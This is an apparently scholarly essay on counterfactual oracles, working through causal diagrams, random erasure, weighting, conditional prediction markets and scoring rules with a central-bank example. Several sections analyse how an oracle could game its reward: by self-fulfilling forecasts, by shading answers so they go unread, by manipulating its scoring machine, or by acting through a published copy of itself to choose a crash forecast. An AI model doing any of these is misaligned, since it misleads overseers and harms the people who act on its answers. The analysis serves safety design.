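*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the counterfactual oracle as a causal influence diagram. This is a causal graph with square nodes for a system's decisions and diamond-shaped nodes for its rewards, which lets readers trace how a decision could earn more reward. In the paper's diagram of a question-answering system that can make self-fulfilling prophecies, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from that state to the reward, so the system can gain reward by making its answer come true.

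To remove this path, they use a twin network, a device from Balke and Pearl (1994) that places the actual world and a hypothetical one side by side. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes the general construction. For the oracle it goes like this:

1. Copy the graph, so that N and F have hypothetical counterparts N* and F*.
2. Let both copies share one background U. If today is a crisis in the actual world, it is a crisis in the hypothetical one.
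3. In the hypothetical copy, delete the arrow into N* and set N* to "unread".
4. Enter whatever is known about the actual day, and compute the probability of F*.

If nothing is known about the actual day, the result is 0.108. In the diagram by Everitt and colleagues, the oracle's reward depends on how well its answer matches the hypothetical outcome. The actual state of the world has no arrow to the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual market.

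They present this as a picture of Armstrong's design, but cutting the arrow into N* makes the target interventional, whereas his formula, 𝔼(F | E), is conditional. The twin network also has a practical problem that Armstrong's scheme doesn't. On a day when the bank reads its forecast, nobody can observe F*, because the hypothetical day never happens. The diagram specifies what the oracle should predict, but rewarding the oracle for accuracy still requires a way to check its prediction.

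In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) gives a different formal version, in which the erasure happens only in a model. His oracle uses two models, a learning world and a planning world. The learning world represents the oracle's real situation, in which it shows answers on a screen, observes what follows and learns how the world responds. The planning world starts from the same current state and uses the same learned dynamics, except that the people in it always see a blank screen. The oracle scores each candidate answer by how well it would describe the planning world two time steps later, then shows the highest-scoring answer on a screen to people in the real world.

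An answer can therefore score well only by matching what happens after a blank screen. No candidate answer changes what the people in the planning world see, so none can make itself come true there. Holtman avoids the do notation, which he considers poorly suited to the more complicated hypothetical worlds he has in mind, but fixing the screen to blank and keeping the current state is still an intervention. As with erasure, the simulated people can notice the blank screen and react. Holtman also repeats the warning that if people in the planning world routinely consult a second oracle, real readers will find the first oracle's answers harder to interpret and use.

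The weak point is the learned dynamics, because the oracle has to predict how people respond to blank screens but never shows any in the real world. Holtman mentions two remedies. Operators could introduce random erasures, as Armstrong does, or the learning system could use past occasions when people received an answer to some unrelated question, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. Operators cannot safely rely on screens that went unread by accident. A learner trained only on the bank's 299 unread days, without data on which were crises, would estimate that the market falls on about 64% of days with no reader. The planning world would then reproduce the conditional forecast, even though the diagram specifies an intervention.

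### Asking after somebody has read the answer

Suppose the official has opened the forecast and asks what the chance of a fall would have been had nobody read it. This is a counterfactual question in the strict sense, like the subjunctive sentence about Oswald. The standard method for answering it has three steps, which von Kügelgen and colleagues call abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means inferring the background from what is known. The staff read 80% of forecasts in a crisis and 99.9% on calm days, so a forecast that somebody read is slight evidence of calm:

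P(crisis | read) = (0.8 × 0.01) / 0.99701 ≈ 0.0080.

The action step sets the forecast to "unread" and leaves that inference in place. Prediction then averages the chances of a fall without a reader:

0.9 × 0.0080 + 0.1 × 0.9920 ≈ 0.106.

The result differs from 0.108 because the official has a little more information than the oracle had when it made the forecast. The difference can't be large, because even if reading the forecast proved that the day was calm, the answer would be 0.1.

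The three numbers fit together. As *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* notes, an intervention that sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. On the 0.3% of days when the forecast goes unread in any case, do(N) makes no difference and the chance of a fall is 0.635. On the remaining 99.7% it is 0.106. The interventional forecast is the average over both:

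0.00299 × 0.635 + 0.99701 × 0.106 ≈ 0.108.

If she waits until evening, the official can use what the market did as well. Say that it didn't fall. Would it have fallen if nobody had read the forecast? The bank's table can't settle this by itself, because it gives separate probabilities for read and unread days and does not say how the two outcomes go together on a single day. One more assumption is enough, namely that the bank's measures sometimes prevent a fall and never cause one. On that assumption, reading prevents a fall on 0.4 of crisis days and 0.05 of calm ones, and the probability that it did so today is

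(0.8 × 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.05) / P(read, no fall) ≈ 0.053 / 0.944 ≈ 0.056.

All these calculations depend on using the same day in both worlds. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires this of AI systems that simulate alternative courses of events. If background factors change unnoticed between the actual run and the simulated one, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the decision. The abduction step matters just as much, because without a well-calibrated estimate of the background, a supposed counterfactual is, in the paper's words, "only conditional generation with causal language attached."

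### Explaining why the answer went unread

Some philosophers would reject the action step. They would say that something must have led to the forecast going unread in the imagined case, and that an account of the case should include it. Backtracking counterfactuals do this by keeping the causal rules as they are and changing the background to explain why the forecast went unread.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. Suppose one rifleman hadn't fired. Under an intervention, he disobeyed or his rifle jammed, but the other man still fired and the prisoner is dead. Under backtracking, the riflemen always follow the signal, so the captain can't have given it and the court can't have ordered the execution. The other man didn't fire either, and the prisoner is alive.

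To get probabilities, they add a rule P_B(u* | u), which gives the chance of each hypothetical background u* when the actual one is u. They then condition on the known facts in the actual world and on the supposition in the hypothetical one. The rule can give more weight to backgrounds close to the actual one, or it can ignore the actual one and set P_B(u* | u) = P(u*). In the bank's case, ignoring the actual background means conditioning only on the supposition that the forecast went unread, which gives 0.635. The conditional forecast is thus an extreme kind of backtracking counterfactual.

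Between the extremes, the answer depends on how readily the background may change. Suppose the official has read the forecast and knows that today is calm. Under a rule adapted from one that von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute to Lucas and Kemp, the hypothetical day is the same kind as today with probability s, and otherwise its kind is redrawn at the usual frequencies. The chance slips that make staff overlook a forecast are always redrawn.

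| s | P(crisis) before supposing the forecast unread | P(crisis) after supposing it | P(fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.669 | 0.635 |

Intervening gives a forecast of 0.1 for a day known to be calm, and only the top row matches it. In that row, the forecast goes unread because of a chance slip, and the day doesn't change. If there is even a one-in-ten chance of drawing a new kind of day, the forecast more than doubles.

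The case for backtracking is strongest when someone wants an explanation. If a colleague asks the official under what circumstances the bank would have missed today's forecast, "there would have been a crisis" is a sensible reply that an intervention can't produce. Historians appear to reason this way about how events could have gone differently. Experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues review suggest that people backtrack more when asked about the causes of a supposed event, though most don't when asked about its effects. Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge, because two models that give the same values for every background yield the same backtracking counterfactuals, even if they differ in which variables cause which.

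That last advantage is a drawback for anyone who needs to know what reading does. A method can't isolate the effect of reading if it gives the same answer whether reading steadies the market or a steady market leads people to read. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, explains the difference with an example from Frank Jackson. You are standing on a high roof with no safety net. I say that if you jumped, you would die. You answer that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net. On Gallow's account, I hold fixed the missing net, while you hold fixed your wish to live. Both remarks can be true, each in its own sense, but only mine describes what jumping would cause.

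Gallow also shows a problem with using backtracking to make decisions. In one example, a person is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic and that the universe began in a particular state. One bet pays $10 if it began in that state and nothing otherwise. Another pays $1 if it did and $11 if it didn't. The first bet is obviously better. But if choosing differently would have meant that the universe began differently, someone who takes the first bet must think the second would have paid $11, and someone who takes the second must think the first would have paid nothing. A decision theory that relies on such counterfactuals therefore recommends the second bet.

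Intervening raises a similar problem in a deterministic world, where a different choice with an unchanged past seems to require a small miracle, a local violation of the laws. Gallow constructs a parallel bet on whether a miracle occurs, and a theory that accepts the miracle again picks the wrong side. His own solution is to deny that a different choice would have changed either the past or the laws, which means giving up a widely accepted principle for combining counterfactuals. The bank can largely ignore this dispute because its staff overlook one forecast in a thousand even on calm days. Its model therefore already includes calm days with unread forecasts, and supposing such a day requires no miracle at that level of detail.

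Intervening is the better choice for a forecast that is supposed to show the market without the oracle's influence. It holds the day's background conditions fixed and gives a single answer once the operators have specified the intervention, whereas backtracking also needs someone to decide how much those conditions may change. Intervening also works in cases where backtracking gives no answer. If the bank installed software that automatically opened and acted on every forecast, no background conditions would lead to an unread forecast, and only a change to the rules could produce one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues handle such cases by adding a switch that can override a variable's usual rule, and they treat an intervention as somebody throwing that switch.

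## How random erasure makes the two forecasts agree

A device that hides forecasts at random is also a switch that overrides the usual rule, except that chance throws it. To see why chance does the job, start with how far apart the two forecasts can be. They differ only in how they weight each background, so subtracting one from the other gives

P(F | N) − P(F | do(N)) = Σ_u P(F | N, u) [P(u | N) − P(u)].

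In the central bank's case, learning that the forecast went unread raises the probability of a crisis from 0.010 to 0.669 and lowers the probability of a calm day by the same 0.659. The gap is therefore

0.9 × 0.659 − 0.1 × 0.659 = 0.8 × 0.659 ≈ 0.527,

which is the difference between 0.635 and 0.108.

Replacing P(u | N) with P(N | u) P(u) / P(N), by Bayes' rule, turns the same gap into a covariance:

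P(F | N) − P(F | do(N)) = Cov(P(F | N, U), P(N | U)) / P(N).

The gap is positive if people tend to miss forecasts in backgrounds where the outcome is likely, and negative if they tend to miss them where it is unlikely.

If an answer is equally likely to go unread in every background, then P(N | u) = P(N) for every u. Bayes' rule then gives P(u | N) = P(u), so every bracket in the sum is zero and the two forecasts are equal. The proof requires no assumptions about the outcome. The gap can also vanish without independence, as it does when staff miss forecasts only because of snow, or when opposite distortions cancel. An operator would have to know how each background affects the outcome to rely on those cases, whereas she only needs to know how the erasures come about to rely on independence.

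### The coin as a switch

Suppose the bank installs a device that hides each morning's forecast with probability ε, whatever the day is like. Call it a coin, and let E be the event that it comes up "erase". Since P(E | u) = ε for every u, a hidden forecast is no evidence about the kind of day. If staff also treat a hidden forecast like one they overlooked, and don't react to the blank screen, then P(F | E, u) = P(F | N, u), and

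P(F | E) = Σ_u P(F | E, u) P(u | E) = Σ_u P(F | N, u) P(u) = P(F | do(N)).

The bank can therefore estimate the effect of an intervention by counting falls on the days when the coin hid the forecast. With a coin, Armstrong's formula 𝔼(F | E) and his description of what would have happened "had its answer not been read" give the same number. The rate ε can be as small as the bank likes, but not zero.

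In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber proves that conditioning can always reproduce the result of intervening in acyclic causal models, meaning those in which no variable is directly or indirectly a cause of itself. This requires conditioning on more than N. Huber starts from every combination of values the variables could take, including combinations that break the model's rules, such as a calm day on which the staff make no slip and yet nobody reads the forecast. That combination has zero probability in a standard causal model. Huber gives it a positive probability, which makes it possible to condition on the proposition that something overrode the rule for N and left the background as it was. The result is exactly P(F | do(N)). Someone who intervenes learns more than someone who observes an unread forecast, because the intervener learns that N was made true and not only that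 it is true.

Huber also shows that this amounts to what the philosopher David Lewis called imaging. Imaging moves each day's probability to the same day with the forecast unread, so calm days stay calm, whereas conditioning on N shifts most of the probability to crises.

The identity holds only if each background has the same probability whether or not something overrides the rule, which Huber's equations assume. In the bank example, using a coin flip to decide whether to erase the forecast meets this condition. A manager who hides the forecast whenever she senses trouble also overrides the usual rule, but her doing so is evidence of a crisis, so conditioning on it doesn't give the interventional forecast.

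Huber also argues that at least one version of causal decision theory is a kind of evidential decision theory that uses all of the agent's evidence, which often includes the fact that she brought about the act herself. The official who deliberately leaves a forecast unopened has this extra evidence, so she shouldn't infer a crisis.

### Coin or accident

The staff can still miss forecasts by accident after the coin is introduced, so some unread days come from the coin and others from the old causes. It matters which of these days the oracle's score depends on.

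| Rate at which the coin erases | P(crisis \| N) | Forecast given "unread", P(F \| N) | Forecast given "the coin erased it", P(F \| E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.669 | 0.635 | undefined |
| 0.01 | 0.160 | 0.228 | 0.108 |
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.122 | 0.108 |

At a rate of 0.01, the coin hides 1,000 forecasts in 100,000 days, 10 of them in crises and 990 on calm days. The market falls on 9 of those crisis days and 99 of those calm days, or 10.8% of the time. The staff miss about 296 of the remaining forecasts, 198 of them in crises. Pooling the two groups gives 208 crises among 1,296 unread days, so the forecast is 22.8%, more than twice the intended 10.8%.

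So the reward should depend on the coin toss. Armstrong's formula already does this because its indicator is I_E. But a programmer could easily implement it by checking whether anyone opened the file, which would make the reward depend on N instead. The reward system should check the result of the toss and give no reward for a forecast that the staff merely overlooked. It should also include the days on which the coin hid a forecast that the staff would have missed anyway. Dropping those days would remove a larger share of crisis days than of calm days and lower the target to 0.106.

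The bank could instead keep scoring all unread days and raise the coin's rate until accidents make up only a small share of them, but it would have to hide about 13% of its forecasts to bring the target within 0.01 of 0.108. Each hidden forecast leaves the market without the bank's help for a day. With the bank's numbers, hiding 13% causes roughly 700 extra falls in 100,000 days, compared with about 53 at a 1% rate.

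### How a coin stops being random

A fair coin isn't enough if the rest of the arrangement ties erasures to the background. (The rate may depend on something the oracle can see, such as the question. The proof then works for each question separately.)

If outsiders can predict the generator, what happens that day may depend on whether the forecast is erased. Suppose our trader, who has bet on a fall, works out the sequence and attacks the market on days when he knows the bank will be without its forecast. If that doubles the chance of a crisis on those days, P(F | E) rises to 0.116. A generator that takes its seed from trading volume or server load is tied more directly to the state of the market, so P(F | E) can change even if nobody exploits the generator.

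Well-meaning staff may undo the randomness by overriding the coin in a crisis, when they most want the forecast. Every scored day is then calm, and the oracle's target becomes 0.1, which is close to 0.108 only because crises are rare. The oracle would never be scored on a crisis, so the bank would have no reason to trust its reports about one.

Discarding episodes afterwards can do more damage. Suppose the exchange halts trading on half of the days when prices fall sharply, the automatic system finds no closing price, and the operators delete those episodes. The coin was fair and the market fell sharply on 10.8% of erased days, but it did so on only 5.7% of the erased days that remain in the data. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a medical case that goes wrong in a similar way. An oracle asked whether a treatment will work gives a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer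 is erased. A hospital that tries only the treatments its oracle recommends will have no outcomes to score in the erased episodes, which are the ones that count.

### Reweighting accidental erasures

An operator without a coin, or with years of records from before she installed one, can still recover the interventional forecast if she knows enough about why answers went unread. The method is to divide each score by the probability that an answer goes unread in that background. The expected reward is then

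𝔼[I_N S(F, o) / P(N | U)] = Σ_u P(u) P(N | u) 𝔼[S(F, o) | N, u] / P(N | u) = Σ_u P(u) 𝔼[S(F, o) | N, u].

The probability of going unread cancels, leaving the score the oracle would expect if every forecast went unread. With a proper scoring rule, the oracle maximizes that expected score by reporting P(F | do(N)).

For the bank, each unread crisis day gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each unread calm day a weight of 1/0.001 = 1,000. The 200 unread crisis days then count as 1,000 days and the 99 unread calm days as 99,000, which restores the true proportions. The weighted falls are 180 × 5 = 900 on crisis days and 9.9 × 1,000 = 9,900 on calm days, for a total of 10,800 in 100,000 days, or 0.108.

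Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, explain the weighting with a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will concentrate on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing each mark by that chance, so that the expected grade is the same as if she had marked everything. When all the chances are equal, as when a coin decides, the weights are equal too and she can leave them out.

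Large weights make estimates noisy. One extra fall among the 99 calm days moves the bank's figure by 0.01, and even after 100,000 days, or 274 years of daily forecasts, the standard error would be about 0.03. A coin with a rate of 1% would reduce the standard error to about 0.01 over the same period. Armstrong and O'Rourke also let several questions share one erasure, which gets more data from each hidden morning, although all the answers from one morning come from the same kind of day.

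The method fails if the operator can't observe the background. If the bank's log doesn't distinguish crises from calm days, every unread day gets the same weight, 1/0.00299 or about 334, and the forecast returns to 0.635. Getting the probabilities somewhat wrong is less serious. If the bank thought its staff missed 0.2% of forecasts on calm days, when they really missed 0.1%, it would give each unread calm day a weight of 500 instead of 1,000 and get a forecast of 0.116.

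Weighting also fails if some background u never produces an unread answer, because P(N | u) is then zero and there are no unread cases from that background to weight. If the staff never missed a forecast on a calm day, the weighted forecast would be 0.9, the figure for crises, whatever the weights.

### Bets that are void unless somebody acts

Economists ran into the same problem with markets meant to guide decisions. In a conditional prediction market, a trader might buy a contract that pays $1 if a company's share price rises, with a full refund unless the board dismisses the chief executive. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that decision makers run one such market for each option and compare the prices. He calls government on this principle futarchy. A refunded bet is like an unscored answer, so the price should settle at the probability of the outcome given the decision, much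 as the oracle's answer settles at P(F | N).

People already infer causal effects from market prices. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) estimates that a candidate named Platner was cutting the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. The estimate comes from how the market price of a Democratic win moved with that of his dropping out, though the piece notes that the news might have changed the party's prospects directly. Hanson's markets would let people trade the two conditional probabilities instead of inferring them, but those probabilities could still be confounded.

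Dynomight made this objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* in June 2025. Suppose traders have heard a rumour that the chair of a company wants to ruin its chief executive. If she dismissed him, that would suggest that the rumour is true and that she may go on to harm the company. The price conditional on dismissal could therefore be low even if any replacement would do a better job. Dismissal in this example corresponds to the forecast going unread.

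Dynomight's sharpest example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The coin with the higher price when the market closes gets flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. A is the better coin to flip, yet traders should pay more for B. If other people find out that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and everyone who bet on it will get a refund, so a bet on B mostly counts when B always lands heads.

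Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this as a real market and revealed which kind of coin B was 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of B rose to 90%, and further derivative markets didn't close the gap. That price would be the correct conditional probability if traders expected the wrong coin to win about 14% of the time, whichever kind B turned out to be, but it isn't the chance that B lands heads if somebody flips it.

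In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that such prices are far above 59 cents and that deciding by them would be a mistake. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, new information comes out, and then somebody decides. The same sequence occurs at the bank, where the oracle forecasts in the morning, the crisis becomes apparent, and the staff then read the forecast or don't. Hanson would let people with inside information trade and would announce the time of the decision just beforehand. At the bank, this would mean that the staff decide whether to read the forecast while they know no more than the oracle does, so an unread forecast would not be evidence of a crisis.

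The Manifold article partly sides with Hanson, since it finds the two-coin market artificial. It also reports a rock, paper, scissors contest in which bettors used conditional markets to choose each move and beat a human opponent 4–3, though its author doubts that this proves much. I would not put much weight on the result either way, because seven rounds of a game of chance can't show whether prices are causal.

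*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't help, because traders can create the confounding themselves. Its example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slight harm. If traders believe that only a prosperous country would approve the bull, approval becomes a sign of prosperity, so the price conditional on approval rises and the market approves it. The example shows that such an equilibrium can exist, but not that it is common, and the essay describes its evidence from a corporate market at Ford as circumstantial.

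Random decisions are the remedy both camps discuss, and they disagree about how well it works partly because bets can be conditional on the decision alone or on its having been made at random. In Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that a futarchy would otherwise accept. A commenter asks whether the bets would have to be conditional on the decision having been random. They would, for the same reason that the oracle's reward should depend on the coin flip. If the market accepts half of all proposals, random rejections make up only about 5% of rejections, so the price given rejection mostly reflects the ordinary ones. An older scheme of Hanson's meets this requirement by having the decision maker roll two dice, flip a coin to set the policy if both show a one, and look only at prices conditional on that roll.

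*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates that mixing in random decisions at a rate ε, while still settling every bet, shrinks the link between approval and prosperity only by a factor of 1 − ε. A 1% coin had a much larger effect in the bank's case, removing more than three quarters of the gap, because the bank's staff rarely miss a forecast and the coin therefore accounts for most of the unread days. With a 5% coin, the market still makes 95% of the decisions, so most of the link remains.

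Randomness also fixes an incentive problem unrelated to confounding. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert who trades last agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is 1/3. If she reports both beliefs truthfully, the company picks wind, the solar market is void, and she earns nothing for her correction. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and she expects to earn 2/9.

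Suppose the company now chooses its favourite 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time, and each score is divided by the probability of the option chosen. The honest expert expects to score 0.1 × 10 × 2/9 = 2/9 for correcting the solar estimate. The lie about wind would lower her expected score by 0.32, so she does better by telling the truth. Chen and colleagues prove that a market can give this incentive in general only if every option has a positive probability. Two experts who disagree only about an option that the company never takes will expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can induce both to be honest. Dynomight uses much the same argument to prove that no payout rule can fix a market that always cancels bets below some price.

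To keep the expert honest, the company must sometimes make the worse investment, though it can do so as rarely as it likes. Rare choices carry large weights, so the expert's possible losses are also large. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) offers a version with the same expected payoffs in which traders buy securities and can lose no more than they paid.

Bets that seldom settle also cost little to manipulate. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a bad contractor, Pork, Inc., bidding against a good one. A coin flip awards the contract 1% of the time, and the market settles only then. Otherwise, officials follow the higher price 80% of the time. Pork risks its money on 0.5% of occasions and wins the contract on about 79%, so it could stake nearly 160 times the contract's value on propping up its price and still break even. *Manipulation in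 Conditional Decision Markets* adds that manipulation turns out to have cost nothing if the market is voided. A counterfactual oracle has no outside traders, but people act on the answers that earn it no score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) notes that randomising the decision can't repair the incentives of an agent with an intrinsic stake in it, and the same limit applies to an oracle that cares about anything besides its score.

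## What each reading rewards the oracle for

Even an oracle that cares about nothing except its score may have a reason to influence its readers, because its answer can affect whether it gets a score at all. Suppose it earns a score S when nobody reads its answer o, and zero otherwise. Its expected reward for giving that answer is

𝔼[R | o] = P(N | o) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | N, o].

The first factor is the chance that the answer goes unread, and the second is the average score when it does. A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the answer changes neither the chance of going unread nor the distribution of outcomes when it is unread. Under the interventional reading, the first factor disappears because do(N) makes the answer unread whatever it contains. The expected reward is then 𝔼[S(F, o) | do(N)].

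### Read mode and reward mode

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) considers an oracle whose mode is set by a coin toss and draws a separate diagram for each result. In read mode, the reward is always zero, so no arrows lead into it. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world. The oracle therefore cannot increase its reward by influencing the world in either mode.

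Whether the oracle still has an incentive in reward mode depends on how "incentive" is defined. Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an intervention incentive on a variable if being able to set that variable freely would let it earn more reward. By this definition, the oracle has an incentive to influence the market, because it could easily predict a market it controlled. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that the definition counts events the system cannot feasibly bring about, and so overstates the incentives that shape its behaviour.

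Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, therefore ask whether a system can change its reward through a variable that its own decision affects. Their example is a program that recommends posts to a user. To isolate the effect of the user's opinions, they consider how often the user would click on one post after a different post had shaped those opinions. Applied to the oracle, the same test would score an answer of 0.108 against the market that would have followed an answer of 0.9. In reward mode nobody sees either answer, so the market is the same and the substitution doesn't change the score. By this definition the oracle has no incentive to control the market in either mode.

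The older definition is still a useful warning that the diagram may be wrong. The 2019 paper points out that a model only approximates reality, and that the right sequence of moves can make the *Super Mario* game environment run arbitrary code. An oracle's diagram might omit an arrow from the hidden answer to the machine that scores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke have to assume that nothing in the answer can manipulate that machine.

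Neither mode's diagram has an arrow from the answer to the choice of mode. This is correct if a coin flip makes the choice, but not if users decide what to read.

### When users decide what to read

Suppose the central bank has no coin and scores its oracle whenever the staff ignore a forecast. To keep this problem apart from confounding, suppose also that they ignore forecasts equally often in crises and on calm days, so that the market falls on 10.8% of unread days whatever the answer was. The score is

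S = 1 − (F − o)².

The honest answer, 0.108, has an expected score of 0.904. A vague answer of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.75. But staff have little use for a forecast of 0.5, and they ignore it 10% of the time, compared with 2% for the honest answer. The expected rewards are then

0.02 × 0.904 ≈ 0.018 for honesty and 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075 for vagueness.

The vague answer earns about four times as much. It would still earn more than the honest answer if the staff ignored it only 2.5% of the time, because its score is just 17% lower. Small differences in how often the staff ignore a forecast can therefore distort it greatly. Suppose that each extra percentage point in the forecast makes the staff 1% more likely to ignore it, starting from 2% at the honest answer. The oracle then does best by reporting about 0.49, which the staff ignore only 2.9% of the time.

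Dividing each score by P(N | o) restores the incentive to be honest in this example, since the expected rewards return to 0.904 for the honest answer and 0.75 for the vague one. But the bank would need to know how often its staff would ignore each possible answer, including answers the oracle has never given. It doesn't need to know this if it scores only the forecasts hidden by a coin flip. If the coin hides 1% of forecasts, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.00904 and the vague one 0.0075, whatever the staff do with the rest.

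Without the coin, the direction of the distortion depends on a seemingly harmless detail of the scoring rule. The ordinary squared-error rule, −(F − o)², never gives a score above zero. An answer that somebody reads still earns zero, so the oracle now gains from being read. The table adds an alarming forecast of 0.95, which the staff ignore only one time in a thousand, and gives the expected rewards under three rules.

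| Scoring rule | Honest answer, 0.108 (ignored 2%) | Vague answer, 0.5 (ignored 10%) | Alarming answer, 0.95 (ignored 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − (F − o)² | 0.0181 | 0.0750 | 0.0002 |
| −(F − o)² | −0.0019 | −0.0250 | −0.0008 |
| F² − (F − o)² | 0.0002 | −0.0142 | −0.0007 |

When a coin decides whether the forecast is read, all three rules rank the answers in the same order, with honesty first. When the staff decide, the first rule favours the forecast they are most likely to ignore, and the second favours the one they are almost certain to open. The third differs from the second only by the term F², which Armstrong and O'Rourke set aside because the oracle cannot influence its value. But an oracle that affects how often people ignore it also affects how often it receives F². Honesty comes first in the third row only among the answers in the table. An answer of 0.15 that the staff ignored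 3% of the time would receive a slightly higher reward.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail when the answer affects whether the condition holds, even if it has no effect on the outcome once the condition holds. One remedy in the paper is to score the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of how far its forecast is from the true distribution. For a yes-or-no event, the score could be −(F₁ − o)(F₂ − o), where o is the forecast probability and F₁ and F₂ are independent outcomes under the same conditions. If p is the true chance, the expected score is −(p − o)². An honest answer has an expected score of exactly zero however often people ignore it. No other answer can do better, though one that people always read would tie. The bank could not use this rule directly because each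 day's market supplies only one outcome. The rule would suit a question about a treatment that doctors give to many similar patients.

The paper's other remedy applies when somebody will use the forecast to make a decision. It rewards the forecaster according to the decision maker's utility, plus a suitably scaled proper score. This could align the forecaster with the reader, but it would also make the oracle's reward depend on what happens after people read its answer, which the erasure design is meant to prevent.

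The second factor, the average score on unread occasions, can also reward influence. In the earlier example, where the staff could see from the subject line whether a forecast was above one half, 0.635 and 0.130 were both honest conditional forecasts, because each was accurate for the mix of unread days it produced. Under the second rule in the table, their expected rewards are −0.0007 and −0.0060, so the oracle does best by answering 0.635. The first rule adds 1 to every score, which raises the expected rewards to 0.0023 and 0.0465 and makes 0.130 the best answer.

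Dividing by P(N | o) doesn't solve this problem. It makes 0.130 the best answer under both rules, because unread days are easier to predict when most of them are calm. To get 0.108, the bank has to divide by the chance that its staff ignore that answer on that kind of day, or toss a coin to decide whether they read it.

### The oracle's own answer as evidence

The distinction between evidence and intervention applies to the oracle's answer as well as to the unread event. An oracle can compare possible answers by treating each one as an intervention, which means estimating what would happen if it gave that answer and everything the answer doesn't cause stayed the same. It can also treat each answer as evidence, which means estimating what else is probably true if it gives that answer. The two approaches agree when nothing else is connected to the answer, but they can differ when something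 is, such as a copy of the oracle.

Suppose a newspaper runs an exact copy of the bank's oracle on the same information, asks it the same question each morning and prints the answer, which is the same as the bank's forecast. Traders read the newspaper and sell if the forecast is above 0.8, which makes the probability of a sharp fall 0.99 in a crisis and 0.95 on a calm day. Otherwise they do nothing, and on days when the bank's staff haven't read their own forecast, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 as before. Whether the staff read the bank's forecast no longer depends on what it contains.

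The table shows the forecast that maximises the expected score under each of the four possible targets. In the left-hand column, the oracle expects the newspaper to print a forecast of 0.8 or lower.

| | Own answer as an intervention | Own answer as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unread event as evidence | P(F \| N, do(o)): 0.635 | P(F \| N, o): 0.977 |
| Unread event as an intervention | P(F \| do(N), do(o)): 0.108 | P(F \| do(N), o): 0.950 |

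In the bottom right-hand cell, the oracle reasons that the newspaper will print whatever it answers. If it answers 0.108, the traders will do nothing, and if it answers 0.950, they will sell. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the second has a higher expected score, 0.953 compared with 0.904, because the market would be more predictable. The oracle therefore chooses the self-fulfilling forecast of a crash, even though only an answer that nobody reads counts towards its score.

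Hiding the bank's copy doesn't help because traders respond to the answer the newspaper prints, and the same program determines both answers. The program is thus a common cause of the hidden answer and the market outcome, just as a crisis is a common cause of an unread forecast and a fall. Armstrong and O'Rourke's equation 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) doesn't hold here, since the hidden answer is evidence about a copy that people do read. Treating the answer as an intervention removes the arrow from the program to the hidden answer, so the hidden answer no longer carries information about what the newspaper prints.

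Intervening on the answer doesn't guarantee a harmless forecast either. If the oracle expected the newspaper to print a figure above 0.8, it would correctly predict that traders would sell, and would answer 0.950 itself. But it would have no reason to prefer that outcome, since it takes the newspaper's forecast as given. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a similar standard, performative stability, which requires a report to be the best one for the distribution it produces. They show that this leads to self-fulfilling forecasts, but it doesn't reward choosing the one with the most predictable outcome.

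An oracle that treats its answer as evidence may not be accurate. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, announcing that a run is certain produces one with 94.6% probability. An oracle whose copy's answer is published would still do best by answering 1, just as if people were reading its own answer. They also show that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence on outcomes is bounded, some scoring rules bring the best report as close as desired to a self-fulfilling forecast. No such rules exist in general for questions with more than two outcomes. Even where they exist, they only make the forecast accurate, so they don't rule out a self-fulfilling prediction of a crash.

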